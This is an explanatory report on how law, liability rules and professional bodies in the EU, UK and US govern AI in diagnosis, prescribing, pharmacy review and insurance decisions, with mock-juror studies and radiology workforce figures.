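The EU's AI Act treats AI as "high-risk" if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. This covers most diagnostic software. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The manufacturer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

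Article 26 adds duties for the "deployer", such as a hospital that uses the system. The hospital must follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties are close to two claims in the safety case for human review, that the reviewer can see the errors and that the reviewer has the authority to act. But Article 26 does not require the hospital to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

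Neither article requires a clinician to approve each diagnosis. By contrast, when an AI system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU lawmakers did not write a similar rule for diagnosis, which fits with the European clearances for autonomous chest X-ray and mammogram software.

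The 2026 Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act, delayed these duties for medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Its other new date, December 2, 2027, is for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as AI for choosing job applicants. The EU's medical device rules already apply.

EU data protection law may also give some patients a right to a human decision. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people can generally refuse a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent. It is debatable whether clearing a healthy woman's mammogram is such a decision. If the software wrongly clears a woman with cancer, the effect on her is significant, but nobody knows this at the time.

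In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose as a device. Its rules do not require a clinician to check every result, and some NHS hospitals use the skin cancer software DERM autonomously. For X-rays, a separate law on medical radiation requires a recorded clinical evaluation of each exposure, which is usually interpreted as requiring a trained person to make the evaluation. An NHS hospital would therefore find it harder to let AI clear chest X-rays without human review than photographs of moles, even if the AI were equally accurate on both.

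England also requires safety cases for health software. There are two standards, each of which requires a log of possible hazards, a safety case report and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician:

| Standard | Who must follow it | Example of a hazard to consider |
|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 | The manufacturer | The software leaves a drug out of its summary |
| DCB0160 | The organisation that uses the software | Doctors at this hospital rely on the summary without opening the notes |

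The clinical safety officer is a clinician who approves the arrangements for using a system, but not each answer it gives about a patient. The officer could insist on a human check where the hazard log supports one, and could ask for evidence that the check works.

### Who may prescribe?

US federal law allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". The prescriber must also authorise any refills, either in the original prescription or later. Federal law largely lets the states decide who is licensed, and this division of power is central to the dispute over Utah's pilots.

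Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen argue in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that Utah's agreement with Doctronic does not settle whether the pilot is legal. They raise two problems, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*. First, an AI system may not be a licensed practitioner. If it isn't, a drug that a pharmacy dispenses on its authority could count as "misbranded", which can bring civil or criminal penalties. Second, Doctronic's software may be a medical device that needs FDA authorisation.

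In Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, Gerke explains that the plain wording of federal law on refills seems to require a licensed human. She adds that a medical device would typically need FDA authorisation even for a pilot. Utah's waiver relaxes only state rules, so it can't remove either federal requirement.

Utah takes the opposite view, that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives agree and would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

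The state's argument about who may prescribe has some merit. States have given nurse practitioners and some pharmacists the power to prescribe, and Congress did not have to approve each change. If Utah's legislature licensed AI systems to prescribe, the state could argue that they were now "licensed by law". But Utah hasn't done this. According to Holland & Knight, its agreements suspend enforcement of certain state licensing rules and do not license the AI.

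Doctronic might instead argue that the licensed practitioner is the physician whose name appears on each refill. That argument is convincing while a physician approves every renewal, but much weaker in the later phases, when the physician will not have seen most cases before the patient gets the drug.

The state's argument is even weaker on the device question, because Utah's authority to decide who practises medicine there doesn't exempt a product from federal device law. Under FDA guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) concludes from the agency's guidance that Doctronic's use of AI meets this definition.

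### What the FDA and Congress have done

Accounts of the FDA's position conflict. Bressman wrote in April that the agency had not commented publicly on the pilot. Later that month, Deseret News (2026) quoted a commentator who said the FDA had indicated that autonomous prescribing was outside its scope. The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor* reports only that the agency had authorised no AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation.

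The FDA's August discussion paper suggests that prescribing may fall within the agency's scope. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the paper gives prescribing medication as an example of a fully autonomous function a device might perform. But Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

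In practice, the pilot can continue as long as the FDA doesn't act. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that wants Utah to suspend AI renewals, quotes the journal article's warning that "nothing will happen" unless the agency acts. But the FDA's inaction doesn't make the pilot lawful, and a future administration could take a different view. A pharmacy that dispensed the drugs might be at risk as well as Doctronic, because the federal rule applies to dispensing.

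A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, the U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), would settle part of the dispute by letting AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. State law would have to authorise the AI to prescribe, and the FDA would have to have approved, cleared or otherwise authorised it, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*. The bill was introduced in January 2025 and was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in July 2026. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

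Bressman takes the bill as a sign that the law is at best unsettled, since Congress would have little reason to permit something already legal. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because according to its title the bill would only "clarify" that AI can qualify. The bill alone would also not make Doctronic's current pilot lawful, because the company would still need the FDA's authorisation, which it does not appear to have.

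The federal Ryan Haight Act generally prohibits online prescribing of controlled drugs, such as strong opioids, unless the patient has had at least one in-person medical evaluation. There are exceptions, but a state pilot can't waive this rule.

Bressman would prefer to license AI much as doctors are licensed. A central body would set national standards for what an AI must be able to do, test it for problems such as false statements and excessive agreement with the patient, and keep monitoring it afterwards. He compares the current situation to US medicine before 1910, when doctors' training varied enormously. Licensing would suit an AI that performs many tasks, but it would not by itself settle whether a person should check each prescription, since hospitals still supervise new doctors who have a licence.

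European rules leave less room for a pilot like Utah's. EU medicines law defines a prescription as a document issued by a qualified professional, and each member state decides which professions may prescribe. In the UK, only an "appropriate practitioner", such as a doctor, a dentist, or a nurse or pharmacist with prescribing rights, can authorise most prescription drugs. AI could draft the prescription in either place, and the law sets no minimum time for the prescriber to read the draft.

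### What must a pharmacist check?

A pharmacist must supervise the preparation and dispensing of drugs in US hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Under the government's instructions to hospital inspectors, a pharmacist should also review medication orders before the pharmacy dispenses the first dose, except in emergencies.

The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, has long recognised similar exceptions. A pharmacist need not review the order first if waiting would harm the patient, or if a doctor controls how the drug is ordered, prepared and given, as often happens during an operation. If the woman with the cough were dangerously ill with sepsis, a nurse could take her first dose of antibiotic from a cabinet in the emergency department before a pharmacist had seen the order. Faster review by AI could be especially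 useful in these cases, because it might warn the doctor about the woman's warfarin when no pharmacist has time to.

A 1990 federal law requires community pharmacies to review every prescription under Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, before filling it. The review must cover interactions, duplicate drugs, wrong doses, allergies and drugs that don't suit the patient's other illnesses. States have generally adopted similar rules for other patients, and make pharmacists responsible for the review. Pharmacists already rely on software for much of the screening. The law is less clear about whether dismissing a warning in half a second counts as a review.

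Some states are more flexible about final verification. Iowa, for example, lets trained technicians check that the right product is in the bottle if the pharmacy meets certain conditions, but a pharmacist must still review the order. Tablet-recognition software could help the technicians, but a rule that lets a technician do the check does not automatically let a machine do it alone.

UK law requires a pharmacist to carry out or supervise the supply of prescription drugs from a pharmacy. Legislation from 2025 allows pharmacists in Great Britain to authorise registered pharmacy technicians to do more of this work. These powers apply to people accountable to a professional regulator, so they don't extend to software.

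### Refusing to pay for treatment

Health insurers often require approval before they pay for a treatment. They may refuse if they decide it isn't medically necessary, which can stop the patient from getting it. California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, prohibits AI from making that refusal.

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny or change a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. California already had a similar rule for human reviewers. According to DLA Piper (2024), the new law also explicitly bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on these grounds.

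Insurers can still use AI to help assess requests. Proskauer (2024) explains that the software must consider the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and records, and can't base its result solely on data about a group. For example, an insurer couldn't refuse a longer hospital stay just because most patients with the same diagnosis go home after three days.

These provisions require a clinician for refusals but not for approvals. This makes sense if the main aim is to protect patients from losing care. Wrongly refusing heart surgery could kill someone, while an unnecessary scan usually wastes money, though unnecessary treatment can also be harmful. The provisions also save clinicians time, because software can approve the straightforward requests and leave the doubtful ones to them.

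A clinician may still sign refusals without properly considering them. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used an automated system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account. SB 1120's requirement to consider each patient's circumstances should make this kind of review harder to defend, but a minimum review time or regular audits would be easier to enforce.

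The National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* reports that several other states prohibit health plans from using AI to make clinical decisions without a clinician's involvement, and that Congress is considering similar bills. Private Medicare plans must already have a physician or another suitable professional review a denial based on medical necessity before issuing it.

In January 2026, the government-run part of Medicare began a six-year trial of AI in approving treatment. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes for wounds, nerve stimulators and some knee operations. Emergency care is excluded. If a request doesn't meet Medicare's rules according to the software, a licensed clinician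 must make the final decision on whether to refuse it.

WISeR pays the companies a share of the money Medicare saves, adjusted for the quality of their work. Some savings will come from preventing useless or harmful procedures, but a company could also earn more from wrongful refusals. The clinicians who make the final decisions work for or with these companies, so they have less independence than a doctor who reviews an AI tool's advice in a clinic. Medicare could test this human check by having outside doctors review a random sample of refusals without seeing the original decision.

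### What doctors' and pharmacists' organisations want

The American Medical Association (AMA) objects to treating prescription renewals as "routine checkboxes", according to The Next Web. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the American College of Physicians has also warned against AI prescriptions. The AMA wants the FDA to oversee generative AI in proportion to its risk, which conflicts with the view that only states should regulate AI prescribers.

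The World Medical Association, which represents national doctors' associations, prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to emphasise that AI should support doctors' judgement and not replace it. The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists takes a similar position in its 2020 statement on AI and wants pharmacists to help choose, test and monitor these tools.

These organisations understand the work better than most lawmakers do, but their members also have an interest in keeping that work. Their general principles don't resolve cases where the alternative to AI is no care, or where a human check makes the result worse. Some clinicians may not want the extra checking. The National Law Review reports that opponents of SB 903, a California bill on AI in psychotherapy, argued that it would burden clinicians by making them repeatedly sign off on routine AI activity. The governor vetoed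 the bill because he considered it too broad.

### Does oversight continue after hospitals start using AI?

Hospitals may comply with the rules when they introduce an AI tool and pay less attention to it later. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of AI tools in clinical use. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after it was introduced. Yesil warns that without clinicians' feedback, a tool's performance could decline unnoticed as patients and hospital routines change.

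Yesil's headline goes too far in claiming that oversight ends when hospitals deploy AI. A study may omit a hospital's monitoring because its authors were interested in accuracy, or because they published soon after the tool went live. Yesil's article doesn't identify the review or explain how its authors chose the studies, so the finding is hard to check. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample, as many as 22% of similar studies could report formal oversight.

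The finding also concerns ongoing oversight of the tool rather than the check on each patient. A radiologist might carefully read every X-ray the AI has marked while nobody at the hospital counts how often the marks are wrong. Laws that protect a doctor's right to disagree with the AI do little to ensure that hospitals track these errors.

Some newer rules do require monitoring. From January 2027, California's Senate Bill 503 will require health providers to monitor decision support for biased effects, such as worse care for a particular race or age group. The AI Act's broader duty to monitor high-risk systems will apply to medical devices from August 2028. In England, DCB0160 already requires organisations to manage clinical risks for as long as they use a system. None of these rules sets a minimum number of past cases that clinicians must re-examine, so a hospital could comply by collecting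 complaints and never discover the patients the AI had wrongly cleared.

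## Who is responsible when AI contributes to a mistake?

Few laws specify how carefully a clinician must check an AI's answer. But if a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the clinician checked carefully enough, and whether the hospital or the software's developer should also pay. Courts have decided very few such cases, so much of the evidence on who is blamed comes from experiments with mock jurors.

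### Negligence and product liability

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that courts increasingly ask what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available. A wrong diagnosis is therefore not necessarily negligent. In the United States, a jury usually decides whether the doctor was negligent after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts rely heavily on independent experts they appoint themselves.

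Product liability concerns defects in a product, such as a dangerous design or an inadequate warning. Under strict liability, the patient has to prove that the defect caused the injury but not that the maker was careless.

Suppose the woman with the cough takes clarithromycin with her warfarin and has a serious bleed. She might have a claim against any of these:

| Who | Likely claim | What might make them liable |
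|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Negligence | Dismissing the interaction warning without reading it |
| Pharmacist | Negligence | Approving the order although the pharmacy's own records show warfarin |
| Hospital | Negligence by its staff, or in how it runs the software | Switching off the warning, or not training staff to use the software |
| Developer | Product liability or negligence | Knowing that its summaries often leave out drugs, and not warning users |

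US courts have long held pharmacists responsible for dispensing the wrong drug or dose. Courts disagree about whether a pharmacist must also warn about a correctly filled prescription, but some have found such a duty where the pharmacist knew of a particular danger to the patient. AI that flags the warfarin could increase a pharmacist's legal risk, because the pharmacist could no longer claim not to have known of the danger.

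Claims against developers face more obstacles. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* reports that US courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, especially if it only gives advice. This may be changing. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, a federal court in Florida let a case proceed in May 2025 on the basis that the chatbot Character.AI could plausibly be a product, though the case concerned a teenager's suicide, not medical software. In the European Union, a new product liability directive explicitly covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It also lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, in some cases where technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

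A patient may well sue both the doctor and the developer. Goldberg Segalla, a law firm that defends such cases, expects the developer to blame the doctor, and the doctor to argue that the software was defective. A human check can therefore protect the developer in court even if it does little for the patient.

### Four cases

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
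| **AI is wrong** | The patient may come to harm, and both clinician and developer may be liable | The patient usually avoids harm, unless the clinician's own choice is also wrong |
| **AI is right** | Harm is less likely, and liability would usually need some other mistake | The patient may come to harm, and the clinician is the most likely to be liable |

Suppose an LLM recommends clarithromycin for a woman who takes warfarin, the doctor prescribes it, and she bleeds. The doctor was probably negligent if the woman's notes mentioned warfarin and the doctor didn't read them. If nobody had recorded the warfarin, a court would consider whether a competent doctor would have asked her about it. The developer might be liable if its software had the warfarin on file and failed to account for it.

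**Rejecting correct advice.** The software warns about the interaction, the doctor dismisses the warning, and the woman bleeds. Her injury is the same as in the first case, but the developer has a strong defence and her lawyer has a record of the warning. The doctor might still have acted reasonably if, for example, no other antibiotic was suitable and the doctor arranged extra blood tests.

The doctor follows the AI's correct advice and switches to a safer antibiotic, and the woman has an allergic reaction that nobody could have predicted. She has been harmed, but nobody was negligent. If the doctor had instead typed ten times the right dose, the doctor could be liable.

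If the LLM recommends clarithromycin but the doctor notices the warfarin and chooses another drug, the wrong advice causes no injury and there is no claim. If the LLM wrongly diagnoses pneumonia and the doctor rejects that but diagnoses asthma when the woman has heart failure, the doctor could still be liable for the delay in treating her heart.

Whether the AI was right affects whether the patient is harmed, but liability also depends on whether the clinician's decision was reasonable when it was made. Jurors have to judge that decision already knowing the outcome, which makes their task harder.

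### Experiments with mock jurors

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how AI affects jurors' judgements of radiologists in a study published in *NEJM AI*. Participants read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage, or a lung cancer, which killed the patient. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. The table combines figures from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

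| What the AI did | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew that only 1% of its all-clears were wrong | About 33% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors knew that 50% of its alarms were false | Not significantly different from no AI | 73.1% |

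Radiologists were penalized for disagreeing with AI that turned out to be right, but agreeing with AI that was wrong did not clearly protect them. The small differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

Error rates helped the radiologists, probably by making the mistake look more understandable. If an AI whose all-clears are rarely wrong also missed the bleed, jurors may conclude that it was hard to see. But the 50% figure is a weaker excuse than it seems, because half of the scans the AI flagged did show the disease, which is a good reason to look at a flagged scan again.

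The team's next experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether a second reading of the scan would reduce the blame. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did when the radiologist read it twice.

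The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions and the patient suffered the same brain damage, so the extra reading reduced the blame without helping the patient. Reading the scan first without AI might help real patients by letting the doctor form an independent opinion, but this experiment measured only how jurors would judge the doctor.

Two earlier experiments were about treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer described a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor gave her either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much. The AI had recommended one of these doses, and the doctor had followed or rejected its advice. The treatment harmed her in every version, so the doctor had either followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1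 to 7. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024, adding German doctors because German courts rely on medical experts.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German doctors, 2023–24 (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Five times standard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
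| Five times standard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

All three groups rated the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose as the least reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the overall pattern held, but for the same dose, following the AI raised the US ratings by about 1.2 points in 2020 and only 0.4 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in other ways.

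None of these experiments reproduced a trial, in which jurors would hear competing experts. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, although lawyers in settlement negotiations consider what a jury would probably decide.

The results still suggest that doctors have a legal incentive to accept the AI's alarms. Suppose AI flags 100 scans and half of the alarms are false. A radiologist who accepts every alarm can't lose a lawsuit for dismissing a correct one, but sends 50 healthy people for unnecessary tests. Few of them would sue. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Bernstein worries about such "defensive medicine". Fear of liability could make automation bias worse.

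### What courts have decided so far

The most relevant US ruling, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), concerned conventional screening software. A man died after a clinic used HeartWise's program to assess his heart. The Alabama Supreme Court ruled that HeartWise owed no duty of care over the interpretation of scans or the diagnosis, because its licence left these to the clinic. The court separately considered whether the man had reasonably relied on what HeartWise said about its program, according to Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*. A developer that promises more in its advertising than in its licence may therefore still face a claim.

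The main rulings on medical AI reported in 2026 concern access to evidence, and no reported decision or settlement from 2025 or 2026 has established how doctors and developers should share the blame. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة* (2026) describes two of them:

- In September, a Texas appeals court rejected a petition from Acclarent over redacted documents. Acclarent makes a navigation system with AI features for sinus surgery. Two patients claim that injuries during operations with the system led to strokes. The company denies the claims, and its owner says there is no evidence that the AI caused the injuries.
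- In March, a federal court in Minnesota ordered the insurer UnitedHealth to hand over some documents about an algorithm that it allegedly used to stop paying for patients' care.

These rulings matter because patients need such documents to show what a company knew about its software's faults.

With a consumer chatbot, there may be no clinician to blame. In July 2026, a Florida pastor sued OpenAI, claiming that GPT-4o had advised him to stay at home and limit his movement, and that he then nearly died from a blood clot in his lungs. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026). The case may help show whether such a disclaimer protects a developer when no professional checks the software's advice before it reaches the patient.

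### Parsons and Rodman on accountability

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue that a doctor should answer for treatment decisions even if AI becomes better at diagnosis. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

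1. A diagnosis can be correct or incorrect, but a treatment decision also involves choosing which risks a particular patient should accept.
2. Guidelines and trials often don't fit real patients, who may have several illnesses or different goals. Good care sometimes means departing from the textbook answer.
3. Somebody has to answer for that departure. A clinician who will be held to account, and expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose.
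4. This accountability is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome.

The first two steps are convincing. The two men described earlier had the same prostate cancer but needed different treatments, and a more accurate diagnosis would not have changed that.

The third step is weaker, because a clinician may weigh options differently without weighing them better. Accountability did reduce automation errors in the flying experiments, but it may also lead doctors to protect themselves at the patient's expense. Jurors might judge a doctor harshly if AI recommended standard surgery for the man with heart failure, the doctor advised monitoring instead, and the cancer spread. In the chemotherapy experiments, participants gave the lowest ratings to decisions that rejected standard advice, although no patient in those experiments had agreed to reject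 it. A record of the patient's reasons would probably help the doctor's defence.

Accountability can also reduce accuracy. Epocrates cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together improved results when the people outperformed the AI, but worsened them when the AI was better. A *JAMA* viewpoint from August 2026 predicts that AI alone will probably provide better "cognitive" care than doctors with AI. Its authors include the head of an AI health company and a technology investor, as TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports. Even if they are right about accuracy, Parsons and Rodman's argument still applies to choices that depend on a patient's values, but it gives much less reason to have a doctor confirm what an X-ray shows.

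### Blame without control

A reviewer can be held responsible for a decision they had no real chance to improve. In an example from the AMA, AI recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the doctor may be unable to verify. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, quoted by Bettelheim, warn that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

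Suppose AI drafts 10,000 prescriptions, 100 of which contain a harmful error, and a doctor has to sign every prescription. For simplicity, assume the doctor never introduces an error into a correct one.

| | Doctor with the full record and enough time | Doctor with a short summary and a few seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 60 | 5 |
| Errors that reach patients with the doctor's signature | 40 | 95 |

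The first doctor's check makes patients much safer, while the second doctor's mainly assigns responsibility. The second doctor could face more claims because the check is so poor. The signatures look the same, so a hospital has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch to know which kind of check it has.

Negligence law should make some allowance for the second doctor, since the standard is what a competent doctor could have done with the same time and information. Those limits would be a good reason to blame the hospital for the working conditions instead. But jurors may disagree, and some professional guidance is strict. According to JD Supra, the US Federation of State Medical Boards said in 2024 that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI", though it also said that how accountable the physician is should depend on the context.

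The objection does not refute Parsons and Rodman's argument, because they require the doctor to reason about the decision and the second doctor does not. It does apply to anyone who uses their argument to defend a rushed sign-off. Such a sign-off still gives the patient someone to question or complain about, but it should not count as evidence of safety.

### Making developers or insurers answer

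In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products harm patients despite being used as intended. It wants manufacturers and vendors to be held responsible instead, along with hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a faulty tool. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs' AI angst* that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform.

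There is a good safety reason to make developers pay for mistakes, since they can correct the software for everyone, whereas a doctor who catches an error protects one patient. Developers also know more about how their products fail. But liability may lead them to add more disclaimers and warnings, which would contribute to alert fatigue. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the *Nature Health* experiment, told AJMC (2026) that he expects software companies to be in a better position to shield themselves from liability.

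The AMA's proposal could also leave some patients without compensation. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the policy would protect doctors who reject an AI's recommendation. If a doctor rejects a correct warning about warfarin and the patient bleeds, the developer has done nothing wrong. If the law also protected the doctor completely, the patient might have nobody to claim from. Lawmakers could avoid this by stating that rejecting AI advice is not negligent in itself, while still letting patients sue over careless decisions.

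Insurance can pay injured patients without a doctor having to take the blame, and Doctronic already has malpractice cover for its AI. Insurers could also charge less for safer software. If each serious injury costs $500,000, an AI that causes one injury per 10,000 prescriptions adds $50 to the cost of each prescription, while an AI that causes one per million adds 50 cents. But an insurer would need good data to tell the two apart, and 250 reviewed cases would not be enough.

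Neither a developer nor an insurer can explain to the man with heart failure why monitoring suits him better than surgery. In October, the AMA published a sensible framework for dividing responsibility. It assigns accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. On that basis, the developer would be responsible for software that ignores a recorded drug, the hospital for giving a reviewer only a few seconds to check a result, and the doctor for the treatment they recommended after talking to the patient.

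## How might the jobs and skills of doctors and pharmacists change?

Parsons and Rodman's case for accountable doctors depends on doctors still reasoning about their decisions, so it matters which parts of the work doctors keep. So far, AI has taken over particular tasks in medicine and pharmacy, not whole jobs, and it has taken over some much more fully than others.

| Task | Doctors | Pharmacists |
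|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | AI transcribes visits, summarises notes and questions some patients. Doctors still examine them. | AI compares medication lists in tests. Pharmacists still ask what the patient really takes. |
| Interpreting | AI assists with scans and diagnoses. It works alone on some eye photographs and moles. | AI flags interactions and unsuitable doses. |
| Deciding | AI suggests treatments. In Utah it chooses or renews a few drugs. | AI advises, and the pharmacist approves the order or phones the doctor. |
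| Explaining | AI drafts messages and discharge instructions. | AI can pick out patients who need a conversation. The pharmacist holds it. |
| Performing procedures | AI marks polyps on the video. The doctor steers the camera and removes them. | Robots pick and pack tablets. Pharmacists give vaccines. |
| Checking | AI acts as a second reader of some scans. | Scanners match barcodes, and AI can compare tablets with a picture. |
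| Answering for the result | AI does none of this. | AI does none of this. |

Diyaben Patel, the Indiana pharmacist quoted earlier, told Drug Topics that AI will take over information processing in pharmacy, leaving pharmacists with accountability, judgement about particular patients and evaluation of the AI tools. That fits the table fairly well. But for some doctors, processing information is most of the job. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, points out that earlier inventions such as CT gave radiologists more to interpret, whereas AI can do some of the interpreting. If AI were to replace any group of doctors early, it would probably be radiologists.

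### Radiology ten years after Hinton's forecast

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read images better than they did. Ten years later, hospitals can't find enough radiologists. *UK radiology workforce gap widens*, a summary of the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, reports that the UK is short of more than 2,300 full-time consultant radiologists, or 32% of the number it needs. The college expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows* reports that the UK has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, including trainees, compared with an EU average of 12.7.

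Radiologists in the United States earned an average of $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). An official projection shows US employment in radiology growing by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations (Eadicicco, 2026, *This job has become the ultimate case study*). The high pay is better evidence of demand than the British shortfall, which depends partly on a professional body's opinion of how many members the country needs.

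Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, adds that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists, the people who operate the scanners. This shortage doesn't bear directly on Hinton's forecast about radiologists, but it suggests that a hospital with faster image reading could still run out of people to take the images.

Hinton later said he had been thinking only of image analysis. AI now matches or beats radiologists on some image-reading tasks, but his advice to stop training radiologists didn't follow from that. Eadicicco reports that radiologists mainly use AI to decide which scans to read first, improve image quality and summarise reports, while doctors still make diagnoses and examine patients. UK doctors need at least five years of specialist training to become consultant radiologists, so if hospitals had stopped training them in 2016,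 almost none would have qualified since about 2021.

Radiology's first decade with AI is a weak guide to its second because most of the software in use looked for one or a few findings. In February, an engineer told Eadicicco that software to fill in reports automatically was probably still far off, but by September, Wu was describing systems that generate preliminary interpretations.

US workforce projections largely leave out AI. HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* reports that the shortage would continue even though the number of radiologists enrolled in Medicare could rise from 37,482 in 2023 to 47,119 in 2055, or to 52,591 if hospitals add training posts. Eric Christensen, who led the research, told Radiology Business (*Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*) that criticism of the projections for leaving out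 AI was "fair" and that nobody knows how AI may change things.

### Why faster reading can need more staff

Suppose a department needs ten full-time radiologists, who spend 60% of their time reading scans and the rest on procedures, meetings and teaching. AI then cuts the reading time per scan by 30%.

| Situation | Radiologists needed |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 10.0 |
| With AI, same number of scans | 8.2 |
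| With AI, 20% more scans | 9.0 |
| With AI, 50% more scans | 10.3 |

If AI cuts the time spent on each scan by 30%, the department needs only 18% fewer radiologists, because AI doesn't speed up their other work. If the number of scans then rises by more than about 43%, the department needs more radiologists than it did before AI. If it started with the UK's 32% shortfall, it had only 6.8 of the ten radiologists it needed, so it would still need to hire after AI reduced the requirement to 8.2.

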